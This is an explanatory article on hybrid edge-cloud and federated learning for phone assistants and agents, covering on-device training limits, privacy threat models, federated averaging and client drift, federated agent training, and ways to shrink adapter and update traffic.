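# Hybrid edge-cloud learning: how deployed agents share what they learn, offload heavy computation and expose personal data

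## What devices learn, what they send and who could be watching

Hybrid edge-cloud learning divides machine learning between the devices people use and the data centres of the companies that serve them. "Edge" means computers close to the user, such as a phone, a car or a small server in a factory, and "cloud" means large shared computers elsewhere. *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Computing on Distributed Intelligence and Model Optimization* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) sorts the hardware into a cloud tier, a tier of nearby edge servers, and the end devices that produce the data. Devices can learn from their own users, exchange what they have learned, and hand over work that is too heavy for them. The best-known method is federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a shared model without giving the operator readable raw data.

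A phone assistant might learn its owner's phrasing, for example that she writes short messages and never opens with "Dear". It might also learn how to book tables, taxis and appointments on websites that each work differently. Similar products exist. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) used Google's Gemini assistant for grocery shopping, food orders and rides, and found the result imperfect but futuristic.

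### Models, updates and agents

The assistant writes text using a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are millions to trillions of numbers that the program multiplies and adds to make each prediction.

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. Suppose the owner types "table for two by the window", but the model had given "by" a low probability after "table for two". The training software measures that error and calculates how it would change with each weight. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient, g. The software then changes the weights from w to w − ηg, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The minus sign is there because g, by convention, points towards more error. One step changes the weights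 very little, so training repeats it many times over many examples.

After training on its own data, a device sends a model update, which is either a gradient or the difference between the model's weights before and after training. With a large model, the device usually trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. In LoRA, the common kind of adapter, the trained weights amount to a fraction of a percent of the original model, according to *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026).

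An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, usually with tools and a memory. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Optimization*, break an agent into five components, and the booking assistant has all of them:

- a policy, meaning the model and its instructions, which together choose the next action;
- a memory of past experience, such as notes on earlier bookings;
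- tools it can call, such as a calendar or a restaurant's booking form;
- an evaluator, which estimates whether the task succeeded;
- structured knowledge, such as a rule to confirm the price before paying.

The assistant can therefore get better at bookings by storing a note, without any change to its weights, so Yang and colleagues consider sharing weights alone insufficient for agents.

### Why a phone learns locally, and why it needs help

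Much of the useful data arises on the phone, as McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google argued in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), using keyboards and photos as examples. People's chat messages differ a good deal from Wikipedia and the other text available in a data centre. The owner also labels the data by typing, since each word she enters is the correct prediction for the words before it. What she types includes passwords and private messages, which is a reason to leave it on the phone.

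Speed, cost and connectivity also favor running models on the device. Niu, Ding and colleagues (2025) write in *Collaborative Learning of On-Device Small Model and Cloud-Based Large Model* that a round trip to a large cloud model typically takes several seconds, while some interactive applications need an answer within tens or hundreds of milliseconds. They cite an estimate by the phone maker Vivo that 300 million users making ten cloud requests a day would cost about 30 million yuan daily, or a hundredth of a yuan per request. A model on the phone also works without a connection, a benefit listed in Google's *About Android AICore*, which describes the Android service that runs such models.

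A device can learn only so much from one owner's data. Geyko and colleagues personalised a model in two stages. A server first trains an adapter on data from many users so that the model learns the task, and the phone then trains a second adapter on its owner's history alone. A few hundred of her records are enough to show her habits, but learning the task takes more varied data than any single device holds. Similarly, she may use a given dentist's booking website twice a year, while thousands of other people's assistants struggle with the same form.

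The phone's hardware is the other constraint. Geyko and colleagues trained the second kind of adapter for a model of 3 billion parameters on an iPhone 17 Pro. The operating system shut down any app that used more than about 6 of the phone's 12 gigabytes of memory. The 3-billion-parameter model fitted within that limit, but an 8-billion-parameter model could train only on examples of up to 256 tokens, and 0.3% of the users' records were that short. Training on one user's 405 records used about half a battery charge, and training on a history of 987 records drained a full charge before it finished. The phone slowed to about half its initial speed as it heated up, and the app had to stay open with the screen on for hours.

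These users were drawn from the hundred with the longest histories in the dataset. In a separate test with a median of 36 records per person, training took a median of three minutes, and the adapters matched those trained on a server. So the technique works on a good phone today, but it uses battery and time in proportion to the amount of text.

Running a model uses less energy than training one, but an agent does a lot of it. Measurements cited in *AgentStop* (2026) put battery use on an iPhone 14 Pro, an older phone, at roughly 0.1% for every 60 to 80 words. At that rate, a booking that took 5,000 words of intermediate reasoning would use about 6 to 8% of a charge. Heat also slows the phone down. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), an iPhone 16 Pro started at about 40 tokens per second and settled at about 24 once hot. People read about 5 tokens per second, according to Zou, Liu and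 colleagues in *EnerInfer* (2026), so a chat would not suffer, but an agent working through steps that nobody reads would take longer. Zou and colleagues also found that polishing a text on the phone, at default settings, drew more than 138% of the power needed to send the job to the cloud.

Many phones cannot take part at all. Android Authority found that the footnotes to Google's Gemini Intelligence page list a minimum of 12 gigabytes of memory. Its article *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) counted seven phones that supported Gemini Nano 4, Google's newer on-device model, in late August. Cloud models, by contrast, can have trillions of parameters. Zou and colleagues write that most phone assistants still send heavy computation to other machines, which is called offloading.

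Geyko and colleagues point out that the language models now on phones, unlike the assistant in the example, ship with identical weights to every user and do not learn from anyone's messages. At most, the software looks up a few personal records and adds them to the model's prompt when a request comes in. Some products do use federated learning across phones, but mainly for much smaller models, such as those that suggest the next word on a keyboard. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit for training across phones at about 10 to 20 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the model in the iPhone experiment.

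### What leaves the phone

Four kinds of material can leave the device.

- Model updates. The phone trains on the owner's messages and sends the change in the weights or the adapter. No sentence of hers appears in it.
- Written lessons. The assistant writes down what it worked out, for instance "this clinic's form rejects phone numbers without a country code", and passes the text on. Another assistant can use it at once, even with a different model inside.
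- Requests and half-finished computations. The phone sends the cloud a question with the context needed to answer it, or runs the first part of a model itself and sends the intermediate numbers for the cloud to finish. The aim is to get an answer, whether or not anyone trains on the material.
- Encrypted raw data. The phone uploads the messages themselves, locked so that only approved programs can open them, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's operator.

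A written lesson is the easiest kind of shared item to read. If the assistant writes "for the Thursday taxi to the dialysis unit, choose the side entrance", anyone who receives the note learns something about the owner's health. Yang and colleagues point out that a readable item can disclose a record word for word, whereas an attacker must first reconstruct the record from a model update.

That extra step gives less protection than it may seem to. McMahan and colleagues noted in 2016 that, for a simple model with one input per vocabulary word, the non-zero entries of the gradient can reveal exactly which words the user has typed. They also noted that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, but that limit still allows an update to contain most of a message. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *The Federation Strikes Back*, survey the attacks that followed and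 conclude that sending updates instead of data does not by itself keep the data private. Intermediate numbers from a half-finished computation carry the same risk.

### Many phones or a few organisations

In each round of federated learning, a central computer called the server sends out the shared model, the clients train it on their own data, and the server combines the results. A client is any participating device, agent or organisation that holds private data. The clients in a round are called its cohort.

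Researchers distinguish "cross-device" systems, which involve huge numbers of phones, from "cross-silo" systems, which involve a handful of institutions. Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri have used cross-device systems. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of cross-silo systems: hospitals training on medical records and banks training fraud detectors. The typical figures below come from Zhao and colleagues and from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

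| | Many devices | A few organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | up to about 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | 5 to 10 |
| Availability | a fraction at any time, often only while charging and on Wi-Fi | almost always |
| Repeat participation | most clients take part once | the same clients can return every round |
| Whose data one client holds | usually one person's | many patients' or customers' |

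With phones, 5% or more of a cohort may drop out partway through a round. The number of participants affects privacy as well as engineering. One phone contributes a small part of an average over 5,000, while a hospital in a group of five supplies a large share of the result, and the other four know who is in the group.

Both settings usually use a central server, but they don't need one. In peer-to-peer learning, each device trains its model, then averages its weights with those of a few neighbours, and over many exchanges the models can gradually converge. No single machine collects everything, and one machine's failure doesn't bring down the whole system. Avent and colleagues point out that somebody still has to choose the model and the training settings. The owner's update also goes to her neighbours' devices, whose users she may have less reason to trust than a large company.

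### Who could be watching

Privacy claims about these systems mean little unless we know which observer they cover. Avent and colleagues warn that a system may have strong guarantees against the engineers who study its results but none against the people who run the server.

An honest-but-curious server follows the agreed procedure, but someone with access to it keeps and studies the data it receives. Under Daly and colleagues' 2024 definition, this attacker cannot write or deploy new code. An employee who can read the stored files but not change the software would fit. A malicious server is harder to defend against because its operator, or an intruder who has taken over the machines, also changes what the server does. The attacker could send the owner's phone an altered model, designed so that the update it produces reveals more of her messages.

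Other participants see less of the traffic. Anyone who controls a phone in the system can inspect each version of the shared model that reaches it, but with a central server they do not ordinarily receive other people's updates. Written lessons weaken this separation because other assistants must be able to read them to use them. Participants can also send harmful updates or lessons, which researchers call poisoning.

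Outsiders take no part in training and only query the finished model. They might try to find out whether the owner's messages were in the training data, or to make the model repeat one. If the model ships inside phones, an outsider can become a stronger attacker by breaking into their own phone and reading the weights directly.

No single defence protects against all four observers. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server, which restricts what the people who run the server can see. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the published result, which guards against people who see only that result.

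### Two definitions of federated learning

McMahan and colleagues coined the term "federated learning" in 2016 for learning by a "loose federation" of devices under a central server. Each client kept its training data and sent the server only updates, which the server had no reason to keep after use. In their method, federated averaging, clients train for several steps and the server averages the resulting weights. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that users still had to trust the server to some extent. Avent and colleagues widened the definition in 2019 to include organisations, and kept the rule that raw data stays where it is.

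In 2024 Daly and colleagues at Google dropped that rule. Under their definition, clients should keep full control over their data, which workloads (the programs that process it) may use it, and how those workloads anonymise their results, wherever the computation happens. They made the change because phones could not train large models and outsiders could not check what the server did with the updates. They added that calling a system federated learning had never been enough to describe its privacy.

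In Google's newer system, which Daly and colleagues described in 2026, phones upload their training data, which the original definition ruled out. The data is encrypted, and a public log lists the only programs that can decrypt it. Google now trains models for Gboard this way.

In 2019 Avent and colleagues, several of them from Google, argued against such a design. They wrote that sending raw examples to sealed server hardware was much less desirable than sending gradients to it, because a failure of the seal would then expose far more. Daniel Ramage of Google is an author of all four papers, from 2016 to 2026. The 2024 paper still lists flaws and leaks in sealed hardware among the open problems. The argument for the change is that the server's software can be checked. Under the old system, a phone owner could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on her own device, but she could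 not verify what ran on the server.

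## Training locally and averaging periodically

Federated averaging and its variants are among the most popular methods in deployed systems, according to Daly and colleagues. McMahan and colleagues designed federated averaging in 2016 to reduce communication, because they expected a phone to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less and to join only a few rounds a day. They expected computation to be much less of a constraint, so they had each phone do more of it between uploads.

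### One round

1. The server picks a random cohort from the available clients and sends each one the current weights, w_t.
2. Client k splits its n_k training examples into batches of B examples and takes one gradient step per batch. It goes through its data E times, which makes E·n_k/B steps.
3. The client sends its final weights, w_k, to the server.
4. The server averages what it receives, weighting each client by the size of its data: w_{t+1} = Σ_k (n_k/n) w_k, where n is the number of examples in the whole cohort.

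A phone that trained on 300 messages therefore counts three times as much as one that trained on 100.

If each client took one step on all its data, the weighted average of the gradients would equal the gradient on the cohort's pooled data, but every step would require a round of communication. McMahan and colleagues used this method as their baseline and counted the rounds each method needed to reach a fixed accuracy. In one test, they treated each of 1,146 speaking roles in Shakespeare's plays as a client and trained a small model to predict the next character. The baseline needed 3,906 rounds, while federated averaging with about 37 local steps needed 41. In a larger test, on 10 million social media posts by more than 500,000 authors, federated averaging trained a next-word model to the target accuracy in 35 rounds, compared with 820 for the baseline.

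The reduction in rounds was smaller when an artificial split of the handwritten-digit images gave most clients only two of the ten digits. The best setting then took 173 rounds, compared with 483 for the baseline. A setting with five local steps took 1,000, about twice as many as the baseline.

Averaging the weights of models that started from different random weights can also produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues saw this with two digit-recognition models, but when both started from the same weights, their average did better on the full training set than either model alone. Federated averaging gives clients the same starting weights in every round.

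For large models, according to Daly and colleagues, the hardware limits described earlier have since replaced communication as the main bottleneck.

### Client drift

Local steps also reduce accuracy. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and two clients hold equal amounts of data. Client A's loss is ½(w−1)², which is lowest at 1. Client B's loss is 2(w−5)², which is lowest at 5 and rises four times as steeply. The gradients, w−1 and 4(w−5), add up to zero at w = 4.2, so that is the best shared weight.

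With a learning rate of 0.1, one local step turns w into 0.9w + 0.1 on client A and 0.6w + 2 on client B. The average is 0.75w + 1.05, and repeated rounds settle at 4.2, the correct value. With ten local steps per round, A moves 65% of the way to its own best weight and B moves more than 99% of the way to its own. The shared weight then settles at about 3.42, where the two changes cancel. If both clients train to convergence, each returns its own best weight and the average is 3, however steep B's loss is.

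| Local steps per round | Shared weight settles at | Average loss there | Rounds to get within 0.05, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 3.20 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.42 | 3.97 | 3 |
| Until training ends | 3 | 5.00 | 1 |

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) called this effect client drift in *SCAFFOLD* and proved that it slows federated averaging even when every client takes part and computes exact gradients. A smaller learning rate reduces the error. With a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, ten local steps settle at 4.11, but each round makes slightly less progress than one step at 0.1 did, so the extra local steps do not speed up training.

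### Correcting the drift

*Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2018) adds a penalty, called a proximal term, for moving away from the server's weights w_t. Client k minimises F_k(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_t‖², where F_k is its ordinary loss and μ sets the penalty's strength. In the example, clients that train to the end settle at 3.46 with μ = 1 and at 4.03 with μ = 10. The stronger penalty also slows training, because each round closes only about a fifth of the remaining gap.

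Operators commonly drop a phone that runs out of time, which skews the model if owners of slow phones have different data. Li and colleagues' server also accepts however many training steps a slow phone completed. When clients differed most, the method raised test accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points over federated averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues found no theoretical advantage when the clients' best weights are nearly the same, so the gain probably depends on how different the clients are.

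Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy cancels each client's pull toward its own optimum. At 4.2, client A's gradient is 3.2 and client B's is −3.2. If A subtracts 3.2 from every gradient and B adds 3.2, both head for 4.2 however many local steps they take. These numbers aren't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates them. Client i follows g_i − c_i + c, where g_i is its gradient, c_i is the average gradient from its own last round of training, and c is the server's estimate of the average across all clients. The correction terms c_i and c are called control variates.

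The method suits hospitals better than phones. Each client has to store c_i between rounds, and *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) points out that phones cannot keep such records because only a small fraction of them join any round. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the method robust when few clients take part at a time, but their bound on the number of rounds contains a term that grows with the ratio of total clients to clients per round. For 10 million phones in cohorts of 5,000, that ratio is 2,000.

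A small error remains even with control variates. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the random choice of examples in each batch and shows that adding clients does not reduce it. The proof covers losses with a single lowest point, like those in the example. It also shows that each client's required computation falls in proportion to the number of clients, up to a limit.

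Reddi and colleagues changed only what the server does. It treats the average change in the weights as a gradient and passes it to a standard optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Adam, a common choice, keeps running averages of past changes and of their squares, and uses them to set a step size for each weight. The phones still store nothing between rounds. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) describes much faster convergence and better validation results than plain averaging on several benchmarks, and Daly and colleagues report significant gains on language tasks.

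This does not remove the drift. In the example, ten local steps would still lead to 3.42, because the average change there is zero and the server has no change to apply. Reddi and colleagues concluded that the clients' learning rate must shrink over time.

### Models that differ from user to user

Even a perfectly trained shared model can fit some clients badly. With the shared model at 4.2, client A has a loss of 5.12, although it could reach zero by training alone. Personalisation lets clients keep part of what they learn local instead of sharing all of it.

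One approach is for the phones to train the lower layers together, since these turn the input into general features, while each phone keeps its own final layers. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) lists this among several options. Another is to mix a shared model with a personal one. The paper itself studies meta-learning, which trains the shared model as a starting point that a few local training steps can turn into a good personal model. For language models, the private part is usually an adapter for each user, as in the iPhone experiment described earlier. The server never receives that adapter, but the jointly trained part still carries information about the user.

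Clustering is a compromise between training one model for everybody and one for each person. In a common design, the server maintains several models, each client picks the one that fits its data best, and the server averages only among clients that picked the same model. Clients A and B would end up in different groups and reach 1 and 5. Each group then has less data to learn from, and the server learns something about the user from the choice of group.

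Whichever design they choose, clients can check whether joining helped them. Yang and colleagues define a client's collaboration gain as its agent's performance on its own tasks after shared training, minus the performance it would have reached by training alone. The average across all clients can improve even when some clients have a negative gain.

### Training without fixed rounds or without a server

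When training runs in rounds, the server has to wait for phones that may never respond. According to Daly and colleagues, Google's system recruited more phones than it needed and dropped the surplus, while Meta's system, Papaya, trained asynchronously. The timing of training can also skew the data. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of American and British English speakers, who plug in their phones at different hours.

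In asynchronous training, a phone starts from the current model whenever it is ready and sends its update when it finishes. The server applies updates once enough have arrived, without waiting for any particular phone, so some updates were computed from an old version of the model. In the example, client B changes the weight by +2 if it takes one step from 0. If that update arrives when the shared weight has reached 4.2, it is about six times too large, because a step from 4.2 would be +0.32. Servers therefore usually scale down older updates. McMahan and colleagues noted that cryptographic aggregation and differential privacy fit most naturally with synchronous rounds.

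In peer-to-peer learning, devices average their weights with their neighbours' instead of waiting for a server. Suppose four phones in a ring hold the weights 1, 5, 3 and 7, and each replaces its weight with the average of its own and its two neighbours'. The weights range from 3 to 5 after one exchange and from 3.67 to 4.33 after two, approaching the overall average of 4. Information travels only one neighbour per exchange, so a large ring needs many exchanges. Local training between exchanges makes the phones' weights diverge again, which brings back client drift.

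### Training agents

Clients can use the same procedure to train an agent's policy. The simplest way is to train on recorded examples of good behaviour. In *Fed-SE* (2025), clients fine-tune adapters on their agents' successful runs and the server combines the adapters.

Agents that operate phone interfaces need recordings of people using apps. These recordings contain screens and taps, but not the instruction behind them, such as "book a table for two". *FedMobileAgent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) generates the missing instructions automatically, both for the whole task and for single steps. It also weights each user's contribution to the average by the number of tasks and the number of steps they recorded. If two users each recorded ten tasks, but one user's tasks took thirty taps each and the other's took three, they contributed equally by tasks but ten to one by steps.

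Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The agent attempts a task, receives a reward if it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to success. Each client estimates the gradient

g = average over attempts of Σ_u ∇log π(a_u | h_u) · Â_u

where π(a_u | h_u) is the probability of action a_u given everything that has happened so far, and Â_u is positive if the attempt went better than a reference level. The client steps along g, because here it wants more reward rather than less error, and the server averages the resulting weights.

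Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on two benchmarks. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.1 million products. ALFWorld sets household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as putting a heated object somewhere. They split each benchmark among 100 simulated clients with 100 task instructions each. In each of 70 rounds, two randomly chosen clients trained for three epochs, sampling 64 tasks per epoch. For comparison, they trained one model on the pooled tasks and three models on the tasks of one client each, all for 210 epochs. The table gives success rates for the smallest and largest of the four language models they tried.

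| Model and benchmark | Three clients, each alone | Pooled data | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ALFWorld | 29.7–45.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, WebShop | 47.7–57.0% | 57.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ALFWorld | 35.7–42.1% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WebShop | 33.6–49.2% | 64.7% | 68.9% |

Federated training beat pooled training in seven of eight comparisons across the four models. This is weak evidence that it works better, because two clients training in parallel sampled twice as many tasks in total as the pooled run, which could account for the lead. Chen and colleagues also describe both training curves for the smallest model on ALFWorld as ending near 50%, which does not match the 64.1% in their results. Federated training's advantage over a client training alone is much larger on ALFWorld and appears for every model, although the single-client figures have no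 measure of variation.

With total epochs held at 210, training locally for five epochs per round worked better than training for one, even though it meant averaging only 42 times instead of 210. On ALFWorld, two clients per round did better than one or four. Varying the number of tasks per client from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

### Different tasks and different environments

Chen and colleagues then made the clients' tasks unequal in three separate ways. Some clients mostly had one type of task, some had far more tasks than others, and some had mostly hard ones. Even at the most extreme settings, the smallest model lost little performance and ended with success rates of roughly 50 to 60%.

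Differences between environments had a much larger effect. On the project's web page, Chen and colleagues report that the shared policy's success fell to nearly zero on both benchmarks when clients interacted with fundamentally different environments. For the booking assistant, the tasks differ if one owner books dentists and another books restaurants. The environments differ if two phones use websites where the same button confirms a booking on one and cancels it on the other, so a habit that one phone learns is wrong for the other.

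They explain the contrast with a bound on how far training remains from a point where the policy stops improving:

O(σ²/(MTτ)) + O(τ²L²δ_task²) + O(τ²L²δ_env²)

Here σ² is the noise in the gradients, M the number of clients per round, T the number of rounds, τ the number of local steps and L a constant describing how sharply the gradient can change. The two δ terms measure how much tasks and environments differ. A language agent can produce an enormous number of texts at each step, so its gradients are very noisy, and Chen and colleagues argue that this noise masks the differences between tasks. They treat differences between environments as unbounded and systematic, so noise cannot mask them.

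The argument is only partly convincing. The noise term shrinks with more rounds but the other two terms do not, so task differences might start to matter in longer training. Both kinds of difference enter the bound in the same form, and the contrast between them rests on assuming that one is bounded and the other is not. The experiment is better evidence than the bound. Yang and colleagues repeat the finding in their overview, but they rely on the same work.

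Earlier results on much simpler agents are similar. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (2022) built environments by blending one common set of rules with a set unique to each client. In tests with 16,000 random seeds per setting, the averaged policy fell further short of the best one as the unique share grew. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) shows why differences in rewards are easier to reconcile than differences in how environments respond. If clients have different rewards but the same environment, the problem stays close to that of a single agent. If their environments respond differently, the same action can immediately earn one agent its reward and leave another stuck where it is. The proof constructs such a case, in which a policy that picks its actions partly at random beats every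 policy that always picks the same action in the same state.

Phone agents encounter both kinds of difference. *FedGUI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, provides six datasets in which clients differ by platform, device, data source and operating system. It also includes seven federated algorithms and more than 20 models to test on these datasets.

The proposed remedies resemble those for client drift. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026), on robot navigation, groups them into personalisation, penalties on local training and changes to how the server averages. The meta-learning paper argues for personalisation, on the grounds that each agent must succeed in its own environment and gains nothing from a policy that is good on average.

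## Sending less per round

A federated system pays for communication in every round, once for each client. Yang and colleagues add up the size of every message during training. If all clients exchange the same amount, the total is

traffic = rounds × clients per round × (upload + download)

A model with one billion 32-bit weights occupies 4 GB, and a phone uploading at 10 megabits per second needs about 53 minutes to send it. In *Fed-SE*, clients sent only an adapter of about 76 MB, which takes about one minute at that speed. If 5,000 phones download and upload that adapter in each of 100 rounds, total traffic is about 76 terabytes, and a phone that joins once transfers about 153 MB.

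Uploading usually takes longer than downloading, because home and mobile connections typically send more slowly than they receive. The server can also send every client the same file, while each client uploads a different one. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) lists the satellite links that serve remote clinics, ships and field stations. The slowest continuous link uploads at 352 kilobits per second, so the 4 GB model would take about 25 hours and the adapter about 29 minutes. If the server waits for every device, the slowest one determines how long the round lasts (*A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, 2025).

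For large models on phones, the hardware limits described earlier matter more than communication, but for organisations with powerful computers, communication can take longer than training. In a simulation in *FedSRD* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025), one round of training a 3-billion-weight model took about two minutes on data-centre processors. Each client would need about ten minutes at 10 megabits per second to send and receive its adapters, which totalled 742 MB.

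### Fewer rounds and smaller adapters

More local steps reduce the number of rounds and leave the payload unchanged, at the price of client drift. Adapters reduce the payload itself.

A language model contains many large matrices of weights. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA learns a change to this matrix as a product BA, where B is 4,096 × r, A is r × 4,096, and r is called the rank. At rank 8, A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than the full matrix, but they can express only changes of this form. In *Fed-SE*, raising the rank from 4 to 8 increased the agents' success rate from 51.8% to 57.5%. Raising it to 16 added only 1.6 points and doubled the payload to 152.5 MB.

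An adapter's size also depends on how many matrices it covers. Yan and colleagues' adapters took about 371 MB in each direction because they used rank 64 and covered every linear layer. The adapter in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (Franklin, 2026) took 8.6 MB, using rank 16 and covering two matrices per layer of a 1.1-billion-weight model.

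Averaging A and B separately can give the wrong update. Suppose each is a single number, and one client learns A = 1 and B = 1 while another learns A = −1 and B = −1. Both clients' updates would change the weight by BA = 1, but the averages are A = 0 and B = 0, so the weight does not change. Clients rarely end up this far apart because they start each round from the same adapter, but the error grows as their data become more different. FFA-LoRA avoids this error by fixing A at its random starting values. Clients train and send only B, and because they all share the same A, averaging the Bs gives the same result as averaging the products.

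Franklin measured these savings with ten clients that had similar data and trained for 15 rounds on 3,000 instruction-and-answer examples. Sending both matrices took 2,578 MB in total and lowered the loss on unseen examples from 1.935 to 1.336. FFA-LoRA took 983 MB and reached 1.361. A third method trained both matrices until the training loss improved by less than 1% in a round, then froze A. It switched at round 6, took 1,533 MB and reached 1.342. Most of the quality gap between FFA-LoRA and sending both matrices therefore came from never training A.

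Freezing A lowered scores more in Yan and colleagues' test, where the four clients specialised in code, medicine, finance and mathematics. On the 3-billion-weight model, the average score on the clients' own subjects fell from 33.9 with ordinary averaging to 28.4 with FFA-LoRA, and the score on one coding benchmark fell from 26.9 to 3.1.

A smaller payload can also increase the number of rounds. *FedLoVA* (2026) lists how many rounds several methods needed to reach the same accuracy. On a sentiment classification task, FFA-LoRA sent 0.39 million numbers per round and needed 903 rounds, while LoRA-FAIR sent 0.78 million and needed 305. FFA-LoRA therefore sent about 50% more in total. On the other five tasks, it sent less.

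### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation rounds each number to one of a small set of values, so it takes fewer bits. On a grid with steps of 0.1, for example, 0.337 becomes 0.3. With 8 bits there are 256 possible values, with 4 bits 16, and with 2 bits 4. Part of the rounding error cancels when the server averages updates from many clients, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

Dubey and Huo compared several kinds of upload at different precisions. Four clients trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, for five rounds on separate portions of Wikipedia text. The table shows perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 31 is equivalent to choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. The model started at 59.2. Upload sizes are totals for all clients and rounds, in GiB and MiB, which are 7% and 5%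 larger than GB and MB.

| What the clients send | Bits per number | Total upload | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to all weights | 32 | 9.27 GiB | 30.8 |
| | 8 | 2.32 GiB | 30.8 |
| | 4 | 1.16 GiB | 30.8 |
| | 2 | 0.58 GiB | 33.3 |
| Rank-8 adapter | 32 | 22.5 MiB | 32.2 |
| | 8 | 5.6 MiB | 32.2 |
| Predictions on shared texts | 32 | 7.67 GiB | 43.6 |
| | 8 | 1.92 GiB | 44.2 |
| | 4 | 0.96 GiB | 43.3 |
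| | 2 | 0.48 GiB | 65.9 |

Quantising the weight changes to 4 bits cut the upload by a factor of eight and barely raised perplexity. The 8-bit adapter cut it by a factor of about 1,700 and raised perplexity by 1.5. Its uploads were about 0.3 MB each, which take seven seconds to send on the 352-kilobit satellite link, compared with about three hours for the full set of changes. The adapter's result depended on its learning rate, and a lower rate gave a perplexity of 34.9. The model is also tiny by current standards, and the clients' texts all came from the same source, which makes averaging easier.

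### Only the largest changes

Sparsification leaves out most of the update. In top-k, the common version, the client sends the k entries with the largest absolute values and the server treats the rest as zero. The client also has to send each entry's position, which takes 30 bits in a model with a billion weights. Sending 1% of the entries with 32-bit values therefore takes nearly 2% of the full upload, or about 78 MB, as much as the adapter in the opening example.

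If a client drops the same small entries every round, they never reach the server, even if they point in the same direction each time. Error feedback solves this by storing what the client left out, called the residual, and adding it to the next update. If Δ is the new update, e the residual and C the compression, the client computes p = Δ + e, sends C(p) and keeps e = p − C(p) as the new residual.

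Suppose that a client's update is (1.0, 0.4, −0.3) in every round and that it may send only one entry.

| Round | Update plus residual | Sent | New residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.4, −0.3) | (1.0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.4, −0.3) |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.8, −0.6) | (1.0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |
| 3 | (1.0, 1.2, −0.9) | (0, 1.2, 0) | (1.0, 0, −0.9) |
| 4 | (2.0, 0.4, −1.2) | (2.0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.4, −1.2) |
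| 5 | (1.0, 0.8, −1.5) | (0, 0, −1.5) | (1.0, 0.8, 0) |

After five rounds, the full updates add up to (5.0, 2.0, −1.5). The client has sent (4.0, 1.2, −1.5), and the residual holds the difference. Without error feedback, the client would have sent (5.0, 0, 0), and the second and third weights would never have changed. But the server receives some of the changes late, after the model they were computed from has been updated.

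Error feedback also works for rounding errors, and Dubey and Huo used it for their quantised weight changes. *FedSparQ* (2025) combines it with sparsification and 16-bit numbers. Franklin describes an earlier method that sends only 0.1% of the gradient per round and relies on error feedback for the rest.

Error feedback, like control variates, suits organisations better than phones because clients must keep a record between rounds. *ReasFlow* (2026) notes that the residual is as large as the model, which would be 4 GB in the opening example, and that residuals can diverge when clients hold different data. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) gives a version for rounds that only some clients join, but this version still needs a stored estimate of each client's gradient. Adapters mostly solve the storage problem, because the residual is then only as large as the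 adapter.

Choosing which entries to send by the size of their changes alone works badly for adapters, because the matrices A and B are multiplied together. A change of 0.01 in one entry of B matters more than a change of 0.05 in another if the first entry's matching row of A is ten times as large as the second's. Yan and colleagues therefore multiply each change by the length of the matching row or column in the other matrix and drop the entries with the lowest scores. Their server combines the products BA, then sends back a sparse change to only one of the two matrices.

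Over 50 rounds, this cut each client's traffic per round from 742 to 74 MB on the 3-billion-weight model and from 616 to 61 MB on a 7-billion-weight model. The average score on the clients' own subjects rose from 33.9 to 35.1 on the smaller model and from 57.0 to 61.2 on the larger one. Yan and colleagues suggest that dropping minor changes reduces the conflict between specialised clients. Nearly half of the larger model's gain came from one medical exam benchmark, so the saving in traffic is better established than the improvement in quality. Choosing changes at random instead of by their scores lowered the smaller model's average by about two points.

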